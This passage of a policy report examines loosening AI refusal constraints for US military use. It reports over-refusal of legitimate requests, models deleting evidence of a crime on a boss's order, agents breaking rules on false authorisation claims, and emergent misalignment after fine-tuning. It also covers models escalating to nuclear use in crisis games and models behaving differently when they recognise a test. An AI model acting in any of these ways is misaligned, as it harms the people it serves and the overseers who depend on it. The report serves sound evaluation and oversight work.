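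In EdgeRunner's own data, refusal rates varied greatly with the questions asked. The company had three language models write variations on the veterans' questions and kept the 1,500 that scored best. Counting refusals the same way for both sets, GPT 4.1 refused 87.3 per cent of the veterans' questions and 52.3 per cent of the variations, while Cohere's Command R+ refused 80.8 and 30.1 per cent.

The form of the answer probably matters too, though neither team tested it separately. A model's training is more likely to stop it from explaining in its own words how to do something dangerous than from picking "B", because the explanation gives the user much more than a sign that the model recognised a rule.

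EdgeRunner sells military models, so it has a commercial interest in high refusal rates, and its paper concludes that armed forces need models built for military work from the ground up. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026), an article about the company's new product, wrongly cites the paper for the claim that well-known models reject military commands about 98 per cent of the time. That figure is for the worst of 31 models, on questions that the veterans picked because models were likely to refuse them. EdgeRunner keeps the questions private for security reasons, though US service members and civil servants can ask to audit them. Still, the company published the embarrassing result for its own model.

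The Virginia Tech team's interest is less obvious. It recommends that procurement officers check systems with its benchmark before buying them, but that gives it no particular reason to want low refusal rates.

### From a refusal rate to blocked tasks

An official deciding whether to loosen a constraint needs to know how often AI systems refuse the requests that staff actually make. The nearest published example is *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 2,390 prompts from a cybersecurity competition in which student teams defend networks against professional attackers. All the prompts had a legitimate purpose, and nobody had selected them for being hard to answer. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 per cent of them overall.

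To turn a rate into a number of refusals, multiply it by the number of requests. Suppose the staff of a headquarters make 2,000 requests a day:

- At 1.7 per cent, they get 34 refusals.
- At 12.2 per cent, they get 244.
- At 98.2 per cent, they get 1,964, and would presumably stop using the model.

Now suppose that 1,900 of the requests concern paperwork and 100 are for summaries of intercepted calls about attacks. One model refuses 2 per cent of each kind, which is 38 paperwork requests and two summaries. A second model refuses two paperwork requests and 38 summaries. Both models refuse 40 requests in total, an average refusal rate of 2 per cent. But the second refuses 38 per cent of the summaries, and the intelligence staff would find it close to useless.

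Real refusals do cluster like this. In the cybersecurity competition, the models refused none of the requests to analyse logs, but 34.3 per cent of those about malware and 43.8 per cent of those about system hardening (closing weaknesses an attacker could use). Models also seem especially likely to refuse to work with transcripts of people talking about violence. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), models refused an average of 44 per cent of requests to identify themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence. A racial slur in an interview almost guaranteed a refusal, even when the speaker didn't mean it as an insult, and intercepted calls can contain similar language.

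Johns and colleagues also report that refusals tend to concentrate in high-stakes questions, such as when troops may open fire or how they must treat detainees. This is plausible, but the models they tested produced only 33 refusals in total. They describe DeepSeek R1's refusals as covering nine categories, although they count only seven refusals from it.

A refusal doesn't always block a task, because the user may be able to reword the request. If the intelligence staff get half of their 38 daily summaries by rewording and write the other 19 by hand in 20 minutes each, together they lose a little over six hours a day, plus the time spent rewording. For routine reports, this is a nuisance. But if one of the 19 transcripts concerns an attack planned for that evening, a 20-minute delay could matter a great deal, so someone should also review the refusals individually.

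A buyer can measure for itself how often a model refuses legitimate requests. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Security-cleared staff could label a random sample of a month's real requests by task and outcome, which would be more useful than either of the published military benchmarks. The count should also include requests that staff have stopped making because they expect a refusal, or the refusal rate will look too low.

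### Whether refusals can cost lives

In *Trust but Verify*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, Perry argues that a model that hesitates or refuses may hinder critical military decisions. Bomb disposal teams need to know about explosives, cyber defenders need to know about malware, and troops learning to resist propaganda need to study it. FitzGerald and colleagues go further, saying that a model must never refuse a soldier's legitimate question, because soldiers work in dangerous situations with little time.

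A refusal can cause a death only if the soldier needs the answer immediately, has no other quick source (such as a manual, a colleague or a second model), and would have received a correct answer. This could happen, but the published refusal rates don't show how often it does. They also leave out the danger that a soldier may act on a confident mistake, when after a refusal he would have known to look elsewhere.

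The argument is more convincing for agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. Campbell and colleagues point out that an agent defending a network can't count on a human to reword a request. If the model refuses to analyse malware, the agent may leave the network exposed and still report that it has finished.

Some refusals, however, are correct. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers sent eight models 322 prompts asking for help violating the law of war, for instance by advising on how to target civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-4o refused more than 98 per cent. A high refusal rate is therefore a sign of obstruction only when the requests are legitimate, as the veterans' questions were.

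A low refusal rate is a bad target on its own. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) published a document in which the Department of Defense asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates". The document doesn't specify which requests the models should stop refusing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant a model with few or no safeguards. OpenAI and the Department deny that the phrase is in the final contract.

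Someone who wants to loosen a constraint should test the model on both lawful requests that it should answer and unlawful ones that it should refuse. The aim is to lower the refusal rate on the lawful requests without lowering it on the unlawful ones. The tests should also include questions to which the right answer is no. Wilkins reports in *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI Is Telling Military Personnel His Boat Strike Was Completely Illegal* that the chatbot on GenAI.mil said an order to kill two survivors of a boat strike would be illegal and that a service member would have to disobey it. The chatbot answered the question rather than refusing it, so a version that refuses less should still give that answer.

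### Choices short of removal

The easiest remedy is to change what users type. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested four Llama models on safe requests that contained alarming words. Rewording the requests, or telling the models to ignore the alarming words, made the models answer substantially more of them without retraining and without losing their protection against harmful requests.

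But explaining who you are, the most natural way to add context, can backfire. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested four small models that a court could run on its own computers. When they added a sentence in which the user claimed to be legal counsel at a national supreme court, three of the four models refused significantly more harmless questions about subjects such as violence and crime. They also tested the models on 1,652 paragraphs from real Swiss criminal judgments. Llama 3.1 8B refused 18.8 per cent of the English versions without the sentence and 69.0 per cent with it, while Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused hardly any.

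Campbell and colleagues found the same pattern among the student defenders. The models refused 21.8 per cent of prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6 per cent of the others. When the researchers removed the mention, the refusal rate for those prompts fell to 13.7 per cent. They guess that models have learned to associate claims of authorisation with attackers, who often make them falsely. Both studies used small or fairly old models, and newer ones may behave differently. Kucherenko and colleagues expect military users to have the same problem, so an agency should test its standard introductory wording before telling thousands of people to use it.

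A model can't check a user's claim to work in bomb disposal, but the agency's login system can. With role-based access, the agency connects verified staff to a version with looser settings, while everyone else keeps the ordinary one. Sometimes only the filters need to change. If filters caused all of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's blank responses, adjusting them for verified users could recover answers to up to 12.8 per cent of the veterans' questions without changing the model. A verified person can still misuse the system or lend someone a login.

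The agency can also ask for a narrower rule. FitzGerald and colleagues want zero refusals, but they also say that military models should keep many safety behaviours, including some that concern harassment, deception and personal information, and that developers should remove only those that prevent soldiers from carrying out a mission. The agency can use its own sample to decide where to start. In the headquarters with 2,000 requests a day, an exception for summaries of intercepted calls could prevent up to 38 of the second model's 40 refusals without changing the rules for the other 1,900 requests.

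## Testing what else changes when a constraint is loosened

The supplier could give the headquarters its exception for intercepted calls by adjusting a filter or by fine-tuning the model. Adjusting a filter would leave the model unchanged, so the only new risk would come from requests the filter used to block, and those are the ones to test. Fine-tuning the model to stop refusing such requests calls for much wider testing, because it changes the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to produce all its answers. Training on one subject can therefore affect the answers on another. EdgeRunner's altered model, for instance, answered more of the veterans' questions but did worse at other military tasks.

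A loss of skill after fine-tuning is fairly easy to notice. Researchers have also found that a model can start giving harmful answers on subjects unrelated to the fine-tuning.

### Insecure code and harmful advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial coding tasks whose answers had security flaws. The journal Nature published their study in January 2026, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises the results. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80 per cent of the time, as the researchers intended. They also asked both models a fixed set of questions unrelated to programming. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful ones that its developers never wanted, about 20 per cent of the time, while the original gave none. For example, the fine-tuned model suggested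 that AI should enslave humans, and it sometimes gave violent advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment and found it in other companies' models too.

In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code didn't cause the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code framed as educational, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The flaws alone therefore didn't cause it. In the harmful examples, the assistant inserts a flaw without the user's knowledge, whereas in the educational ones the user asks for the flaw for a good reason. A plausible explanation is that the harmful examples strengthen a general tendency to act against the user, which then shows up in other answers. Researchers still don't know how the behaviour spreads.

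Later studies found the effect less often. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only two of 12 open-source models became misaligned consistently. Larger models were more prone to misalignment, and the consistent cases were concentrated among DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters. These results offer little reassurance to armed forces, which usually want the most capable models and so tend to buy large ones.

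In the same study, the models learned the coding task before they became misaligned, so stopping the training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90 per cent of the performance on the task. A supplier should therefore test versions saved during training as well as the final one. Customers who fine-tune a model through a supplier's online service often can't access those earlier versions. They can instead train in smaller steps, which in the study removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the performance.

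Repairing a misaligned model may be harder than it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports experiments in which a handful of good examples seemed to realign models almost at once. The researchers then noticed that the good and bad examples differed in length, which explained most of the apparent repair. When they made the lengths similar, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. A supplier that believes it has repaired an altered model should test it again after every further round of training.

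The percentage of misaligned answers can also mislead. It depends on the questions, the judge and how bad an answer must be to count, and it may include answers that are incompetent rather than misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways, and that a low rate can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour. If an altered military model gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of test questions, its buyer needs to know whether those answers are spread across every subject or all concern the treatment of prisoners.

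### Whether lawful military training has the same effect

The educational control is encouraging for anyone who wants a model to help with lawful military work. A model that explains to a soldier how to recognise a roadside bomb is helping the user for a legitimate purpose, which is much closer to the educational examples than to the hidden flaws.

But the training data has to show the purpose. A question about explosives with a full answer looks the same whether a bomb disposal officer or a bomber asked it. The supplier could include the user's job and task in each example, though the model might then learn to help anyone who claims to be a soldier. The control also involved computer code, and a purpose that makes insecure code harmless may not make advice about killing harmless.

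Loosening a constraint seems more likely to make a model more obedient in general than to make it hostile. If the training rewards full answers to every request, the model is not trained to distinguish lawful requests from unlawful ones. The training data should therefore include some requests that the model ought to refuse, paired with refusals.

Published tests of a model's public version can't show what else changes when a constraint is loosened for a military version. Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a document that sets out how the model should behave. According to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), the company told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". A buyer therefore needs test results for the exact model it will use.

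### What refusals hide in a crisis

A refusal can hide what a model would have advised. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine models played a country that could destroy its rival with nuclear weapons and face no retaliation. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine chose a move when the researchers presented the decision as part of an academic game. A model altered to refuse less may also answer the direct question, so someone should test what it recommends before a commander uses it.

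Research on such recommendations in simulated crises predates the current models. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of a model each run a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each day, each copy chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of three scenarios ten times with each of five models. All five models showed some escalation, often sudden, even in the scenario that began peacefully.

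GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, used them in about 7 per cent of its actions, and its output once included the justification "We have it! Let's use it."

The gap between 0 and 7 per cent can't be attributed to safety training alone, because GPT-4-Base also lacked training in following instructions. The researchers expected less precise answers from it for that reason. A reduced-constraint model normally keeps its ability to follow instructions. The study didn't include such a model, so it can't show how one would behave.

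*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the opponent's choice. The action could differ from the announcement, and the 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an "accident" would replace it with a more extreme one.

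At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. (King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives 95 per cent as the figure for nuclear threats. The paper gives that figure for nuclear signalling by both sides and also for actual use.) All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two after GPT-5.2 had chosen a slightly less extreme action. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

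GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, while its win rate against other models rose from zero to 75 per cent. In one game it held back for most of 18 turns, then chose nuclear strikes just before the deadline. It called them "strictly limited" to military targets, but the accident rule turned them into all-out war. Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have approved it as a cautious adviser.

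The critics disagree with Payne, and with each other, about where the escalation comes from. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute it to the texts that models learn from. Nuclear strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about backing down or accepting defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie also point out that games between models are evidence about models, not about how people would behave.

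League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation comes from the rules of the game. They work at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and ran their own crisis game with AI players. The two sides avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson gave one side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and the players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they say they can't tell which difference from Payne's game mattered.

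Payne's rules support their suspicion. The side that takes the more extreme action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gains enough territory wins. A model trying to win therefore has good reason to escalate. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the other scenario details. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games is a small sample.

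Finding that goals were the cause would hardly reassure a military buyer, though, because staff officers normally give an adviser an objective, and often a deadline and a list of options.

These games are most useful for comparing a model before and after an alteration. If both versions play the same game, a bias in the rules affects both. The tester should choose a game in which the original model usually avoids war, because if 95 per cent of its runs already go nuclear, the altered version has little room to do worse. Each version should play many times and with several wordings, since earlier work cited in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) found that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changes the decisions.

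The same comparison is needed for smaller decisions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) reports that all three models tested in its military simulation chose some civilian targets, and did so more often as the simulation went on. A test that stops after the first few decisions could miss the increase.

### Following unlawful instructions

*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before giving AI agents government power, governments should verify that the agents will obey the law even when someone tells them not to. Recent tests suggest that many agents would fail.

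In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) had 16 models monitor staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect the firm's profits. In the messages, an employee finds evidence of fraud, goes to confront the chief executive in the basement, and then writes that he is stuck there and bleeding. The chief executive tells the AI that the man has been "taken care of... permanently" and asks it to delete his messages.

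Each model faced this scenario ten times. Twelve of the 16 deleted evidence in at least half of their runs, and seven did so every time. In total, the models deleted the evidence in 105 of 160 runs, usually after explicitly reasoning about the crime. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never deleted it, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the man in all ten runs.

This is much worse than the result when researchers asked directly for help with war crimes, which most models refused more than 90 per cent of the time. The two tests used mostly different models, but they also made different kinds of request. The order to delete messages was part of a job, came from the boss and would have been routine in other circumstances. *The Law-Following AI Framework* itself warns that the high refusal rates may not last in long conversations or when a model acts with little supervision.

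*Evaluating Contextual Illegality* covers routine actions that become unlawful because of the circumstances, using four situations in company law. For example, editing a document is normally fine but may be a crime during an investigation. The best models consistently did the lawful tasks and refused the unlawful ones, so it is possible to build a model that can tell the difference, though other models did much worse. A military version of the test could include two requests for a strike plan against a warehouse, the second made after a report that families are sheltering there.

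An agent may break a rule if someone merely claims to permit it. In the experiments reported in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), compliance collapsed in every model when a manager claimed to authorise an exemption. This matters a great deal in an armed force, where people have ranks and real waivers exist. Telling an agent to obey the law may not help much. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* describes tests in simulated businesses, where agents received instructions that would breach European law on AI or data protection. Telling them to comply with the law did not reliably make them do so.

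### Tests for the analyst's model

Suppose a supplier has fine-tuned a model to summarise intercepted calls about attacks. The testers should give the original and altered versions the same five sets of requests:

- Real transcripts, with a list of the facts that each summary must contain. This catches both remaining evasions and invented details.
- Requests near the edge of the exception, which the model should still refuse, such as filling in the details of an invented transcript.
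- Everyday questions about health, money or a quarrel with a colleague, to look for emergent misalignment.
- Requests for advice in a crisis, with and without a deadline and with and without a stated goal.
- Pairs of orders that differ in one fact, which makes one lawful and the other unlawful. In some pairs, a senior officer should claim that a waiver applies.

The rulebook questions that Johns and colleagues wrote would be useful to add to the last set, because they test whether the altered model still gets the rules right. The testers should report each set separately and read the answers that changed.

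Large changes don't take many trials to find. If an altered model gives harmful answers to 20 per cent of everyday questions, the chance of seeing none in 20 independent trials is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1 per cent. Rare failures take many more trials to rule out.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5 per cent:

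(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. Therefore *np* ≈ 3, and:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a run of that length with no failures would happen less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
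|---|---|
| 10 | 26%, or about 1 in 4 |
| 100 | 3%, or about 1 in 34 |
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or about 1 in 330 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or about 1 in 10,000 |

The first row applies to the four models that never deleted evidence for Rivasseau. Ten clean runs are encouraging, but they are compatible with a model that would delete the evidence a quarter of the time. (The shortcut gives 30 per cent here, because it is less accurate for small numbers of trials.)

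Showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 requests takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may still be too high, because a headquarters that makes 2,000 requests a day would see a failure every five days on average. If the answers have to be checked by hand, checking 30,000 of them at a minute each takes 500 hours.

A model also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in 10,000 requests has only a 5 per cent chance of a clean run of 30,000, while one that fails once in 100,000 has a 74 per cent chance. If there is a single failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so showing the same bound of 1 in 10,000 would have taken about 47,000 trials. The testers should decide beforehand how many trials to run and what to do about a failure. If they fix the model, the earlier clean trials no longer count,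 because those were run on a different model.

The calculation rests on several assumptions, all of which can easily fail:

- *The trials are independent.* Running one prompt 30,000 times says a lot about that prompt and very little about any other. If testers write 300 situations and run each 100 times, and the model either always fails or never fails in a given situation, they really have 300 trials and an upper bound of 1 per cent. League and Dawson compare repeated runs of one model to weighing a steak 100 times with the butcher's thumb on the scale.
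- *The trials resemble real use.* A random sample from a quiet month contains few crises, and GPT-5.2 showed how much a deadline can change a model's behaviour. The bound also says nothing about an enemy or a dishonest user who searches for the one wording that works.
- *The testers notice every failure.* If they miss half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*, and they need 60,000 clean trials.
- *The model behaves the same way when it is not being tested.* Models sometimes recognise a test, which could make them more careful than they would be in use.

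For these reasons, claiming a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 requires at least 30,000 trials without a failure. Where a single failure could kill someone, having a person check each answer would often take less work than proving that the checks are unnecessary.

### Who can test in secret

The supplier knows the model best, but it has a commercial interest in the result and may not be allowed to see the real transcripts. The analyst's own unit has the transcripts but probably lacks the expertise or the time. League and Dawson list what serious testing of AI in crisis games would need, including classified information, a lot of computing power and a version of the model that doesn't change during the study. They say few institutions have all of these, and propose that military gaming centres, universities, AI companies and national laboratories such as their own work together. Keeping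 a copy of the model on the laboratory's computers would solve some of the security problems, though the newest models may not be available to install there.

Much of the testing can use unclassified material, such as everyday questions, games between fictional countries and invented unlawful orders. If the supplier lets outside testers use the altered model, only the tests with real transcripts have to happen on the classified network. A cryptographic hash can then confirm that the outside testers and those on the classified network tested the same model the analyst will use.

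The Pentagon's independent Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees trials of weapon systems before troops receive them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed weapons delivery. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former senior defence officials said the cut might speed things up but could remove critical independent oversight.

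A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the testing office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. The changes streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programmes to cover, some in fields they didn't know. They also said that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. The testing office also lost secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

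GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programmes. GAO's report is about weapon systems, and a language model that summarises phone calls may not count as one. Whoever approves the analyst's model should therefore name the people who will test it, and check that they have the clearances, computers and time to do it.

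## Checking what the law still forbids

Several of these tests need someone who knows which orders are lawful. That knowledge matters more under an "any lawful use" clause, because the clause lets the state use the system for anything the law allows.

Treaties, customary international law, the Constitution and statutes set legal limits that bind everyone in government. Other limits come from policies, such as presidential memoranda and Pentagon directives. The official who issued a policy can usually rewrite it, even if it looks as strict as a statute, and some policies allow waivers. Many of the best-known American limits on military AI are policies.

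### The law of armed conflict

Suppose the analyst's summary mentions the house where the two men are meeting, and her commander considers bombing it. Three rules apply:

- *Distinction.* He may aim only at fighters, at civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and at military objects. Two members of an armed group planning a raid on a barracks are probably lawful targets. The neighbour who sold them lunch is not.
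- *Proportionality.* He must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. If a family lives upstairs, their likely deaths count against the strike.
- *Precautions.* He must do everything feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians, for example by waiting until the men leave.

These duties fall on people, whatever software they use. A commander who relies on a five-line summary when he has the transcript and an hour to read it may not have done everything feasible to verify the target. But "excessive" and "feasible" have no numerical definition, and careful lawyers can disagree about the same strike. In practice, calling a strike lawful often means that a commander made a reasonable judgement with the information he had.

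The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out the rules of distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions. The United States never ratified it, but accepts that customary law binds its forces to all three. The federal War Crimes Act also makes it a crime to murder people taking no part in the fighting.

Article 36 of the protocol requires its members to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States does similar reviews under its own policies. These reviews consider a weapon's expected use, so they can't establish that a particular attack is lawful. They may also be quick. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that in September 2026 Hegseth ordered lawyers to complete reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they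 need. Counter-drone equipment that isn't a weapon, such as a passive sensor, won't get an extensive review. A model that summarises phone calls isn't a weapon in the ordinary sense either, so an approver can't assume that a weapons lawyer has looked at it.

### Directive 3000.09 and human judgment

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, is the US Department of Defense's main policy on weapons that select their own targets. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only the targets an operator has selected.

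The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Department for copying this phrase from the 2012 version without clearing up its ambiguity. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", though people often say it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained this about the 2012 version, and the 2023 version didn't add either rule.

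One reason the standard is vague is that it has to cover very different situations. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a salvo of missiles, so an officer may have to make the important judgement when switching the defences on. The same arrangement would be alarming in a drone hunting for people in a city. However, leaving the standard undefined makes it hard to tell when someone has broken it.

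The directive's approval process is more definite:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. They check, among other things, that its design limits where and for how long it can attack, that it stops or asks an operator if it can't stay within those limits, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.
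2. Before troops receive it, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research, and the three officials decide again. This time they look for results: realistic tests, trained operators, clear ways to switch the weapon off, a monitoring regime and a finished legal review.
3. If a later version differs so much that it falls outside the approval, it must go through both stages again. The relevant differences include changes to its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings.

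The third step matters most for reduced-constraint deployments. If a supplier fine-tunes a model inside an approved autonomous weapon to refuse less, someone should ask whether the weapon needs new approval. The directive requires new approval only if the changed weapon differs "substantially" from the approved one, and it doesn't define that word.

Several kinds of weapon don't need senior approval, including semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review if one of the reviewing officials asks. A waiver doesn't suspend the law of war or the directive's separate instruction that the armed services carry out legal reviews. A provision in the U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense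 Directive 3000.09* covers telling lawmakers about waivers.

Outsiders have little evidence of how demanding the process is. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through it, according to a report quoted by Lawfare.

The directive also leaves out cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and anything that isn't a weapon system, so it doesn't cover the analyst's model. It probably wouldn't cover a model that ranks houses for a commander to bomb either, if the model runs separately from any weapon and a person picks the target. Such a model's errors could still kill the same people as a weapon's errors. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told members of Congress that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted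 that someone supervising several AI systems could spot a bad recommendation in time.

Military planners expect the human role in targeting to shrink. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing the change. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the new doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and says that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official replied that the Department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That describes current practice, which Directive 3000.09 doesn't guarantee.

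On 5 June 2026 the president gave the Department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews afterwards. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the definitions because people still can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is. On 16 September, almost two weeks after the deadline, Military Times still cited the 2023 directive as the rule. Readers relying on the directive may want to check the date on their copy.

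### The 2024 framework and its replacement

For a short time, the United States had a list of banned uses of AI in national security. President Biden issued a national security memorandum in October 2024 together with a framework for agencies. The framework prohibited, among other things, using AI to:

- track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights;
- infer a person's religion or politics from biometric data alone;
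- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight;
- remove human control from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

Other high-impact uses required risk assessments, testing and human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these safeguards, for instance if they would seriously obstruct critical operations.

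Some of the bans mainly repeated existing law, but others went further. For example, no general US statute stops an intelligence agency from guessing someone's religion from a photograph, so the ban on doing so depended on the framework.

The White House memorandum of June 2026 rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which evidently includes the framework. It gave officials 90 days to produce a new policy on AI in national security systems. In the meantime it set broad limits against censorship, ideological bias and "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* contrasts these limits with the administration's earlier directives, which had avoided such restrictions. But a ban on unlawful surveillance forbids only what the law already forbids, and the ban on unauthorised surveillance depends on who can authorise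 it. The memorandum also creates no right enforceable in court, so a person who believes an agency has broken it would need to sue under some other law.

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, however, put the Department's own extra limits under review. In a sentence that R Street Institute quotes, Hegseth told the Department's AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the new strategy. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the strategy was one of three memoranda that he issued on the same day, and its deadline for putting "any lawful use" language into contracts fell on 8 July. That requirement made the law the main limit on suppliers' products.

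As GovCIO Media describes it, the Barrier Removal Board's waiver power would cover much of Directive 3000.09, including requirements that the deputy secretary can't waive under the directive.

| Limit | Kind of rule | Who can change or waive it |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction, proportionality and precautions | International law | No US official acting alone |
| Ban on murdering people who take no part in the fighting | Federal statute | Congress |
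| Warrant for phone companies' location records | Constitution | Courts, by reinterpreting it |
| Ban on "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance | Presidential memorandum | The president |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Pentagon directive | Defence secretary; the deputy can waive it |
| "Responsible AI" tenets | Pentagon memo | The Department's leaders |

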